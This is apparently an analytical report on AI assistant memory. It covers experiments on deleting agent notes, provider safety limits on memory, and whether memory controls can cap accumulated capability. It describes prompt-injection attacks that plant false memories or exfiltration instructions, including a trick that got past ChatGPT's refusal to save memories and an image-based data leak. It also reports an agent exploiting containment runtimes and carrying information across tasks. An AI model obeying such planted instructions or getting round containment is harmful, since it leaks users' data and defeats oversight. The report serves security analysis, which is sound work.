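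The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers, so deleting the note about the rock seems to have removed the first agent's entire advantage. The agent usually failed to rediscover the trick within the hour. The experiment tested only three selected agents in a simple world, but it changed only the notes, so it is good evidence that the notes caused the gain.

The deletion was also unusually thorough, because the researchers searched both memory files for every mention and the agent had no searchable archive of old chats. None of these studies reset a commercial assistant after months of use and then repeated the user's old tasks, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain in that case.

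*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested the effect of deleting an agent's saved notes partway through a task. When the agent's context filled up and the software cleared it, the researchers either left the notes alone, blanked them, or replaced them with notes from a different task. Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points, and replacing them lowered it by 11.5. In a shopping task, blanking them lowered it by 29.4 points. The model had been trained specifically to use notes, so losing them might affect other models less. The test also covered only notes on the current task, not memory of earlier ones.

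Personal facts can be harder to erase than the tricks on the island. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in several memory systems. Deleting the passage that disclosed a fact led the assistant to answer fewer questions about it, but 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from what remained. After a language model chose further passages to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. A person's job or illness leaves clues in many conversations, whereas the trick with the rock was useful only if the agent's notes described it.

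## Limits on memory set for safety and security

Providers have sometimes limited memory for reasons other than privacy. The clearest case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025 with memory disabled. If notes can make an agent better at its work, they could also make it better at something dangerous, so a provider might want to limit memory to prevent that.

### Why ChatGPT agent had no memory

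ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and read connected apps such as Google Drive. OpenAI disabled its memory out of concern that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal what ChatGPT remembered about the user, according to the launch's safety document, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an assistant wrongly treats as instructions.

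In an example on OpenAI's help page, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment containing instructions to get a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another website. If the agent had memory, an attacker could use such a comment to request details the agent remembers about the user instead.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. ChatGPT agent fit this description. OpenAI disabled memory, which reduced the private data the agent could reach, and limited which internet requests it could make from its command line. The agent could still send information out in other ways, such as by filling in web forms.

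OpenAI's tests help explain its caution. In one set of tests with its visual browser, the agent resisted 95% of prompt injections. It resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator running the o3 model, resisted slightly more of both, at 80% and 75%. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation requests that OpenAI added.

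Saved memories normally go into the prompt, so the 78% figure is probably more relevant. Disabling memory didn't help the agent resist injections, but it left less to steal. Users could still connect Gmail or Google Drive, which may contain far more private information than memory does. However, users choose which apps to connect for a task, while memory would be included automatically.

### The biological classification

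In the same system card, OpenAI classified the launch as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Its threshold for High was that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met this threshold.

OpenAI listed the agent's disabled memory as a protection against prompt injection, but not against the other two product risks in the same table, which were mistakes by the agent and harmful requests from users. It did not give the agent's possible danger in biology as a reason for disabling memory.

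### Whether OpenAI later turned memory on

OpenAI wrote at launch that it might revisit the decision. The agent's release notes have only two entries, for the launch and for its extension to Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August 2025, and neither mentions memory. OpenAI has since retired the agent, apparently without announcing memory for it.

Its successor, ChatGPT Work, does have memory. Shlok found that its agent can't edit ChatGPT's profile of the user, so a prompt injection shouldn't be able to rewrite the profile directly, though it might still get the agent to reveal its contents. Willison tagged a post about ChatGPT Work "lethal trifecta".

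### How injected text gets into memory

An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the conversation ends, because the injected text is no longer in the context window. If the assistant saves that text to memory, it can affect later conversations.

Suppose a supplier sends a price list containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to remember that the user converts currencies at the supplier's rate. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant also saves this false preference. A month later, the user asks for the sales report in a new chat. The software adds the saved preference to the prompt, and the totals come out wrong. The price list isn't in that chat, so the user has little reason to suspect it.

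Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed in 2024 that prompt injection could alter ChatGPT's memories. His *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes a Google document containing a list of false facts. ChatGPT saved each one as a memory when the user referred to the document in a chat. Injections in images also worked. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from them, but Rehberger got past the refusal a few times by placing a request for a picture before the request to save a memory. An injection could also delete all of a user's memories.

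OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because text from a stranger could change the user's profile and affect every later chat.

In September 2024, Rehberger demonstrated a more serious attack in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction to add an invisible image to its replies. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and included the user's text, so loading the image sent that text to the attacker. Because the instruction stayed in memory, someone who had five chats a day and didn't notice for 30 days would leak about 150 conversations, while an ordinary injection might leak one.

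OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but Rehberger found that a website or document could still make ChatGPT save memories, Futurism reported.

### Attacks reported in 2026

The security company Radware found a similar problem in ChatGPT more than a year later. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the user shares a file containing instructions that look legitimate, and ChatGPT writes them into its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). The OECD entry's AI-generated summary adds that data thefts had already occurred, but that may be a misreading, since Radware describes leaking the data in its own demonstration.

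Newer models are harder to fool. In April 2026, Rehberger tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*. He had ChatGPT create an image containing a puzzle in dark text on a black background. The puzzle's solution was a set of facts about the user. He then gave the image to Claude on a new account and asked it only to "analyze this".

Claude saved false memories in five of ten attempts, for example that the user was a 43-year-old NASA astronaut named Neo, even though in all ten it either detected a possible injection or questioned whether to save the information. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Anthropic has since changed how Claude saves memories, so the result might be different now.

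Claude's hidden instructions told it never to store commands word for word, and Rehberger found that commands were harder to plant than facts. However, a false fact can do just as much damage. For example, a false memory that "the user converts currencies at the supplier's rate" would lead to wrong figures in a sales report.

### How memory controls affect a saved injection

An injected memory, like any other, affects a reply only if the assistant saves, keeps, selects and applies it. A control can stop the attack at any of these steps.

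A user who finds an injected memory can remove it by deleting both the memory and the chat that contains the malicious text. Deletion can't recover data that the assistant has already sent to an attacker. It also doesn't help if the attack deletes the user's memories, which can then be restored only from a backup or an earlier version.

In 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, and Rehberger advised users to click the message and check what had changed. A background process that rewrites memory after a chat may give no such warning. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists memory actions among the data that workspace agents can record, which could help a company's investigators trace a bad entry.

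Read-only access to memory prevents an agent from saving a prompt injection, even if the model tries to follow it. The agent can still read the stored information, though, and might send it to an attacker. Disabling memory, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, protects against both risks.

The same difference applies to ChatGPT's two kinds of temporary chat. Both should stop a suspicious document from planting a memory, but a Personalized chat can still access existing memories, which an attacker could steal. An Unpersonalized chat can't access them.

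Rehberger mainly recommended that developers keep an assistant from using tools automatically once untrusted content has entered the chat. The Codex setting that excludes conversations with web searches from memory applies much the same idea, but an agent may learn its most useful lessons in those conversations.

### Anthropic's tests before the wider release

Anthropic first released Claude's memory to work teams. Its September 2025 announcement said that memory introduced "new safety considerations" and promised more testing before a wider release. When Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers in October, it said it had tested "sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases", as quoted in BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. The tests looked for three problems, which the following invented examples illustrate:

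- **Harmful patterns in conversations.** A user says in several chats that their colleagues are plotting against them. Claude remembers this as background and starts to treat it as true.
- **Too much accommodation.** Claude remembers that a user took criticism of a business plan badly, so it praises the next plan even though the plan is poor.
- **Attempts to get around safeguards.** A user tells Claude in one chat that they are a licensed security tester, then relies on that memory in a later chat to get help with an attack.

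Anthropic said that some of Claude's responses in the tests "needed refinement" and that it had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions", according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. The statements quoted by BGR and Engadget give no failure rates and don't describe the adjustments, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were or how well Anthropic fixed them.

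The third problem comes closest to dangerous capability, but it concerns what Claude is willing to do. A false claim about being a security tester might persuade Claude to attempt an attack it would otherwise refuse. It wouldn't teach Claude how to carry out the attack, whereas a record of which methods had worked might.

### OpenAI's safety context

In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT can use limited context from earlier chats for safety, even in a temporary chat or when the user has turned memory off.

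OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the exception exists because a request that looks harmless can mean something different after an earlier conversation. For example, someone might describe wanting to hurt a former partner in one chat, then ask in another how to find out where a person parks their car. If ChatGPT has no information about the first chat, it may simply answer the question.

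A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, without specifying how long, and says ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

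In OpenAI's tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how often ChatGPT still failed.

OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT unhelpfully cautious. For instance, if a summary described a novelist's research as a threat, ChatGPT might give a guarded answer later, and the novelist might not know why.

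Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude and reported that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could still get detailed information about harmful substances by opening a new one. These summaries are meant to prevent this kind of problem. The nonprofit also warned that teenagers could get less restricted answers by deleting what Claude remembered about them.

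Memory controls can therefore reduce safety. Deleting a note about a user's distress may make an assistant more likely to agree to help with a dangerous task, although deleting a note about a working method may make it less able to help.

### Reasons for each limit

| Measure | What it protects | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: memory disabled, July 2025 | Remembered information about the user | Attackers could steal it through prompt injection |
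| Claude: adjustments to memory, October 2025 | Users' wellbeing, and Claude's safeguards | Tests found responses that needed refinement |
| Claude: instruction not to store commands word for word, seen in April 2026 | Later chats | None published; Rehberger wondered whether earlier attacks had prompted it |
| ChatGPT: safety context used even with memory off, described in May 2026 | Users at risk, and people they might harm | Warning signs can be spread across several chats |
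| Claude: no memory of material that breaks its usage rules, August 2026 | The user, according to Anthropic | The user's safety and privacy |

None of these reasons concerns the possibility that an assistant might become more capable as its memory grows, though the last measure comes closest to limiting that in practice. Anthropic says Claude doesn't store anything that violates the company's Acceptable Use Policy, even if the user has allowed sensitive topics. This should keep instructions for building malware out of memory, for example. But Claude has to recognize the violation, and many notes that would help with an attack look harmless by themselves, such as which version of a program a company runs.

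OpenAI warned in the agent's system card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the agent's capabilities, because more prompting, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal abilities the tests had missed. Months of saved notes could have a similar effect, but OpenAI didn't mention memory there.

OpenAI has also said it may explore using methods like safety summaries for biology and cybersecurity. These could help ChatGPT recognize someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests across many chats. The methods would still depend on signs of harmful intent, so ChatGPT might not react to a user whose requests all seemed legitimate, even as it got better at the work.

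## Whether these controls cap accumulated capability

An assistant's notes could make it better at dangerous work even if every request looks legitimate, so it matters whether the ordinary memory controls would limit the improvement anyway. A cap on accumulated capability is a limit that holds for every user at all times. In the earlier notation, a provider picks the largest improvement B that it will accept on a task, and the cap requires

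P(W, s) − P(W, nothing) ≤ B

for every s that a user or an agent could build up.

Lowering the average improvement is much easier than capping it for every assistant. Suppose 95 of 100 users reset their assistant every month and the other five never do. The average assistant then has far fewer notes, but those five are as capable as before. If one of the five users is planning an attack, the lower average doesn't limit what that user's assistant can do.

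### What a cap requires

To work as a cap, a control has to meet five conditions:

1. It covers every store the assistant can read. If a method is in a saved note, an old chat and a script, deleting two of the three copies may leave performance unchanged.
2. It works without the user's cooperation, because the people who gain most from the notes have the least reason to delete them.
3. It acts before the gain matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a lab test in which the model worked on its own for 29 hours before it could break into one build of a widely used browser, then took 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. A 30-day retention period is more than 17 times as long as the whole test.
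4. It prevents rebuilding, either from leftover copies or by rediscovery. On Cloos and colleagues' simulated island, the agent that lost its note about jumping still got a block onto the highest point, only more slowly.
5. Someone other than the user can check it. Anthropic puts a crossed-out icon beside the title of any Claude chat that started with memory off, so the user can confirm the setting, but an outside evaluator can't.

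The table applies these conditions to the controls as the providers documented them in late 2026.

| Control | Covers every store? | Works without the user's cooperation? | Acts in time? | Prevents rebuilding? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Unpersonalized temporary chat | Nearly, but the user can paste in notes | No | Yes, from the first message | Not if the user saves the chat | Only an eligible Enterprise customer, for 30 days |
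| Memory switch in a personal account | No; files and skills are separate, and so is Claude's chat search | No | Yes, while memory is off | Claude ignores chats held during a pause; ChatGPT may use them later | No |
| Claude, organization's memory switch | No; some projects and products keep their own memory | Yes | Yes, if memory was off from the start | No; old entries become usable if an owner turns memory on | Yes, on Enterprise plans, which log the switch |
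| Deletion or reset | No; chats, files and skills can remain | No | Only if the user acts early | No | Hardly; an empty memory list doesn't rule out other copies |
| Claude Enterprise, custom retention period | No; projects have a separate period | Yes | Not for gains that come within 30 days | No; each update restarts the period | Partly; Anthropic doesn't log members' edits |
| Claude Managed Agents, rollback | No; it restores one document at a time | Yes, but the developer has to act | No; someone has to notice a problem first | No; transcripts remain | Yes, for changes inside the store |

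None of these controls meets all five conditions. Temporary chats do well, except that the user has to choose them. An organization's switch removes that weakness but does not cover every memory store.

### A reset in a consumer account

Suppose a Claude subscriber has prepared the monthly sales report with Claude for a year, partly in ordinary chats and partly in a project. The subscriber resets memory, which deletes every topic and all project memory, then turns memory back on and asks for the May report. Claude may still be able to read:

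- **Past chats.** From an ordinary chat, Claude can search all chats outside projects. From inside a project, it can search only that project's chats. If the user explained the method in the project, opening the new chat there is enough to put it within reach.
- **Profile preferences.** A standing instruction such as "convert currencies at the month-end rate" isn't part of memory.
- **Project files**, such as the uploaded checklist.
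- **Skills**, if the user saved the method as one.
- **Connected apps**, such as a mailbox containing an email that lists the steps.

The reset removes conclusions that Claude drew from many conversations. Suppose the user corrected a small mistake in each of twelve reports, and Claude combined the corrections into one note on how to avoid such mistakes. No single chat contains that note, so to recover it Claude would have to find all twelve corrections and combine them again. A reset is therefore more effective at removing lessons drawn from months of work than a method that the user once wrote out in full.

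OpenAI's equivalent control also turns memory off, so ChatGPT can use less than this immediately after a reset. But the old chats and Library files remain.

A thorough user would have to check more places in Gemini. Google lists separate controls for stored activity, saved instructions, skills, connected apps, Gemini Spark, and Gems, which are custom versions of Gemini with their own instructions. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete what other Google services, such as YouTube, saved when the user accessed them through Gemini.

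### A rollback in a managed agent

Developers have more control over an agent's memory than consumers do, but restoring one document does not restore the whole agent.

Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent on 1 September and approves it. On 12 September the agent learns that orders above $5,000 wait for a manager's approval, and that two smaller orders go through at once. It saves this as a tip. An auditor notices the split orders in late September, and the developer restores the document to its text from 1 September. To return the agent to the state that the company approved, the developer would also have to deal with:

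- other documents in the same store that repeat the tip, and up to seven other stores attached to the same session
- any new store that a dream created from sessions after 12 September
- transcripts of those sessions, from which a later dream could draw the same lesson
- sessions still running, which may already have the tip in context; Anthropic doesn't let developers detach a store from a running session, so they would have to end it
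- skills, instructions and attached files, if anyone copied the tip into them
- spreadsheets, emails or tickets in which the agent wrote the tip down and could read it again
- the model, if the company has switched to a newer one since the test

Restoring everything would also undo improvements the company wants to keep. According to Anthropic, Netflix's agents remember corrections that people make mid-conversation, so staff don't have to update prompts and skills by hand. A company that works this way may have no other record of those corrections, and a complete rollback would bring back the old mistakes along with the old limits. Most developers would probably restore only the one bad document and hope that the tip hadn't spread.

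The company could check whether the rollback worked by repeating the September test. If the agent still splits orders, either the tip is still stored somewhere or the agent has worked it out again from the approval rule.

### Why privacy filters miss the target

A privacy filter excludes information based on the harm it could cause if the wrong person saw it. That harm has little to do with how much the information improves the assistant's work, which is what a cap on capability would have to be based on. For example, Claude's default filter leaves out sensitive topics such as health but keeps the user's "technical preferences and coding style" and "project details and ongoing work".

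If a programmer with diabetes mentions both the illness and a fix for a crashing script, the filter excludes the illness but keeps the fix, the only one of the two that might help Claude with the next script.

A privacy filter would also limit capability when private information is useful for dangerous work. A saved password could let an agent into a system it would otherwise have to break into, and notes about a person's illnesses and family troubles may be the most useful ones for defrauding that person. But research on software vulnerabilities or laboratory methods seldom depends on private information.

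A filter designed to limit capability would be harder to design than a privacy filter, because the same note can help both an attacker and a defender. For example, a record of how to exploit a software flaw also helps a security team decide what to repair first. OpenAI acknowledges that some defensive work needs techniques with offensive uses, and it gives approved defenders more access than other users. A capability filter would similarly have to consider who the user is and what the notes are for, while a filter for medical information can mostly go by subject.

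### The best case for the controls

An Unpersonalized temporary chat is close to the system that testers usually examine, a model with no notes from past work. It may even be weaker, because OpenAI also removes plugins from these chats, whereas testers tend to give a model every advantage. In the browser test, Astra could use web access, research tools and up to 64 subagents. If T is the set of tools, then it should usually be true that

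P(W, nothing, T in the chat) ≤ P(W, nothing, T in the test)

In a chat that doesn't draw on memory of earlier conversations, a model that failed a dangerous task under the testers' conditions would probably fail it too, and months of earlier conversations couldn't change that. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do the task is therefore stronger for such a chat than for a regular one, where the memory could contain anything.

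The argument still has limits, because an expert user might guide the model better than the testers did, and the model can learn a good deal within one long temporary chat.

Organizations can enforce some of these controls without relying on their members. If an organization forbids memory in its ChatGPT workspace, a member can't override the restriction by choosing a Personalized temporary chat. A Claude Enterprise owner can turn memory off for everyone, and Claude can't search past chats if the company manages its own encryption keys, because Anthropic stores those chats encrypted. A company that does both removes Claude's main ways of using earlier conversations, though skills, files and some project memory remain.

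Owners who leave memory on can still roughly measure how much it accumulates. Anthropic includes memory entries in an organization's data exports, so an owner could compare two monthly exports to see whose entries had grown and on what subjects. This would be slow, and members might reasonably object to their employer reading their entries.

Developers of managed agents can go further by giving every customer's session the same read-only store that they used in testing. If the agent has nowhere else to write, each session starts with the store the developer tested, regardless of what the user wants. This comes closest to a real cap among the documented controls.

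### Users who want the gain

The objection to relying on these controls is that anyone who wants a more capable assistant can leave memory on. Most people who do so will be ordinary customers with good reasons. Wisedocs, a company that checks documents with Claude agents, says memory sped up verification by 30%. If that means 1.3 times the speed, a batch that takes ten hours with memory would take 13 without it. Few managers would accept the slower process to guard against a risk if no one has shown them evidence of it.

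A user who works only in Unpersonalized chats can also save notes in a text file after each chat and paste them into the next. ChatGPT then has much the same information as it would with memory on, and neither the memory setting nor a reset affects the file. Turning memory off for a whole company has the same weakness if employees can keep such files or use personal accounts.

A user who pastes in saved material has to decide what to save, keep it up to date, and pick the right part each time. This is easy with a page of instructions but impractical with thousands of documents, which is why companies pay for memory systems. An agent that can search files reduces this work, since the user only has to point it at a folder. People planning something serious might also put in effort that a casual user wouldn't.

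The objection therefore applies to people determined to get around memory controls, but the controls can still limit capability that builds up unnoticed. Most people never think about what their assistant has learned, so the default settings determine what it keeps. Starting more conversations without old notes, or letting notes expire, would keep more of these assistants close to the tested model. If one user in 10,000 deliberately kept notes elsewhere, a default could still affect the other 9,999.

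An agent might also try to keep notes against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful cyber actions that the model begins without an authorized request. A user's privacy setting does little to stop an agent from writing itself a reminder in a shared spreadsheet. Read-only access does more, but it depends on the security of the computer running the agent. In one OpenAI test, Astra exploited 10 of 22 programs like those in OpenAI's own systems, including four of five runtimes, the software that executes an agent's code. OpenAI surrounds such programs with further layers of containment, so this doesn't mean Astra could escape in practice.

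### Persistent memory in OpenAI's safety tests

OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It doesn't mention persistent memory in its September 2026 account of those tests, but it calls the results "a lower bound", as it did for ChatGPT agent.

The browser test came closest to measuring the effect of accumulated state, since Astra's work on the less protected build presumably helped it attack the official release. But the test didn't include a fresh agent attacking the official release for comparison, so it is unknown how many hours the earlier work saved.

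Astra already meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which covers attacks on well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore doesn't argue that Astra is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out such attacks, so there is no such argument for saved notes to undermine. In one test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw from its training and used that. Knowledge of this kind is in the model's weights, so a memory reset would not remove it.

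In two areas, OpenAI still relies on its models lacking dangerous capabilities. It concluded that Astra doesn't reach Critical in biology because the model scored below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that level. Astra came closest on predicting how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which cells, the best version scored 0.45 against 0.75. An agent with notes from months of similar predictions might score higher, perhaps enough to pass where the gap is small. The gains in other studies are on different scales, so they can't show whether notes would be enough. Passing one test also wouldn't necessarily change OpenAI's overall rating.

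The second area is self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This score was below OpenAI's threshold for High. Memory could plausibly matter here, because someone who has worked on a codebase for a year knows where its problems tend to be. But the evidence is mixed. Asawa and colleagues found that memory helped very little in their own series of codebase tasks.

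On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and handles recurring work, so it has the time and storage to accumulate useful files. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reused Astra's ratings and did not separately assess a dot that had been working for months. This makes little difference in cybersecurity, where the model is already rated Critical. In biology, however, a dot's rating is based on tests of the model, even though the dot's store of files grows as it works.

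OpenAI tested whether persistence affects a dot's behavior. In one test, it sent a dot 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. About a third of the emails were attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Other tests gave Astra a simulated time budget of up to a year, which specified how long the model could work but didn't provide a year's worth of notes.

A further test put a series of tasks in one persistent environment and checked whether the dot stayed within the limits of each. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, the figure was 19.7%. There were no severe violations. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise 8.6% only to

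1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 14%

The higher figure could be chance, or the risk per task may grow as the environment fills up. If it does grow, clearing the environment between unrelated jobs would improve safety even if it had no effect on capability. The appendix doesn't mention resets or expiry. Its safeguards are mainly monitoring, rules about when a dot must ask the user for confirmation, and a second model that reviews risky commands. This account of the safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, so OpenAI may have considered more than it published.

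Access rules seem to affect what Astra will do in cybersecurity far more than memory is likely to. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited under ordinary safeguards, and 92% under the reduced restrictions for approved defenders. Gains in most of the memory experiments were less than 20 percentage points.

OpenAI's safeguards also work better with more history. The company warns that a user can combine harmless-looking steps from different sessions and accounts into an attack, and it has given its monitors more context for high-risk users. This kind of monitoring needs the provider's logs rather than the agent's notes. Some developers send requests with nothing to connect them, and OpenAI then can't piece together what an agent has been doing.

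### Better models and the same notes

A limit on stored text wouldn't hold capability constant, because models are getting better at using what they store. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it listed memory among the capabilities that had improved. It has also said that its newer models write fuller, better-organized notes and choose more carefully what to remember. If a company limited its agent to 150 notes in 2025, a 2026 model could do much more within the same limit.

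The models are also improving without notes. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Both terms in P(W, s) − P(W, nothing) therefore change with each release, so a test of accumulated capability needs repeating for each new model.

To measure the effect of a reset, a provider would have to give an agent the same dangerous task three times, once with empty storage, once after weeks of related but harmless work, and once after the reset. Three attempts as long as Astra's browser test would take about 123 hours, plus the weeks of harmless work.

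### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

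According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that isn't among the most advanced may still pose systemic risk through its "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model, and arguably includes a memory system. Regulators could have grounds to ask what a model can do after a year of saved work. But recognizing scaffolding as a source of risk doesn't by itself oblige a provider to test for this. The Act also classifies the model itself, whose weights don't change as customers' notes accumulate.
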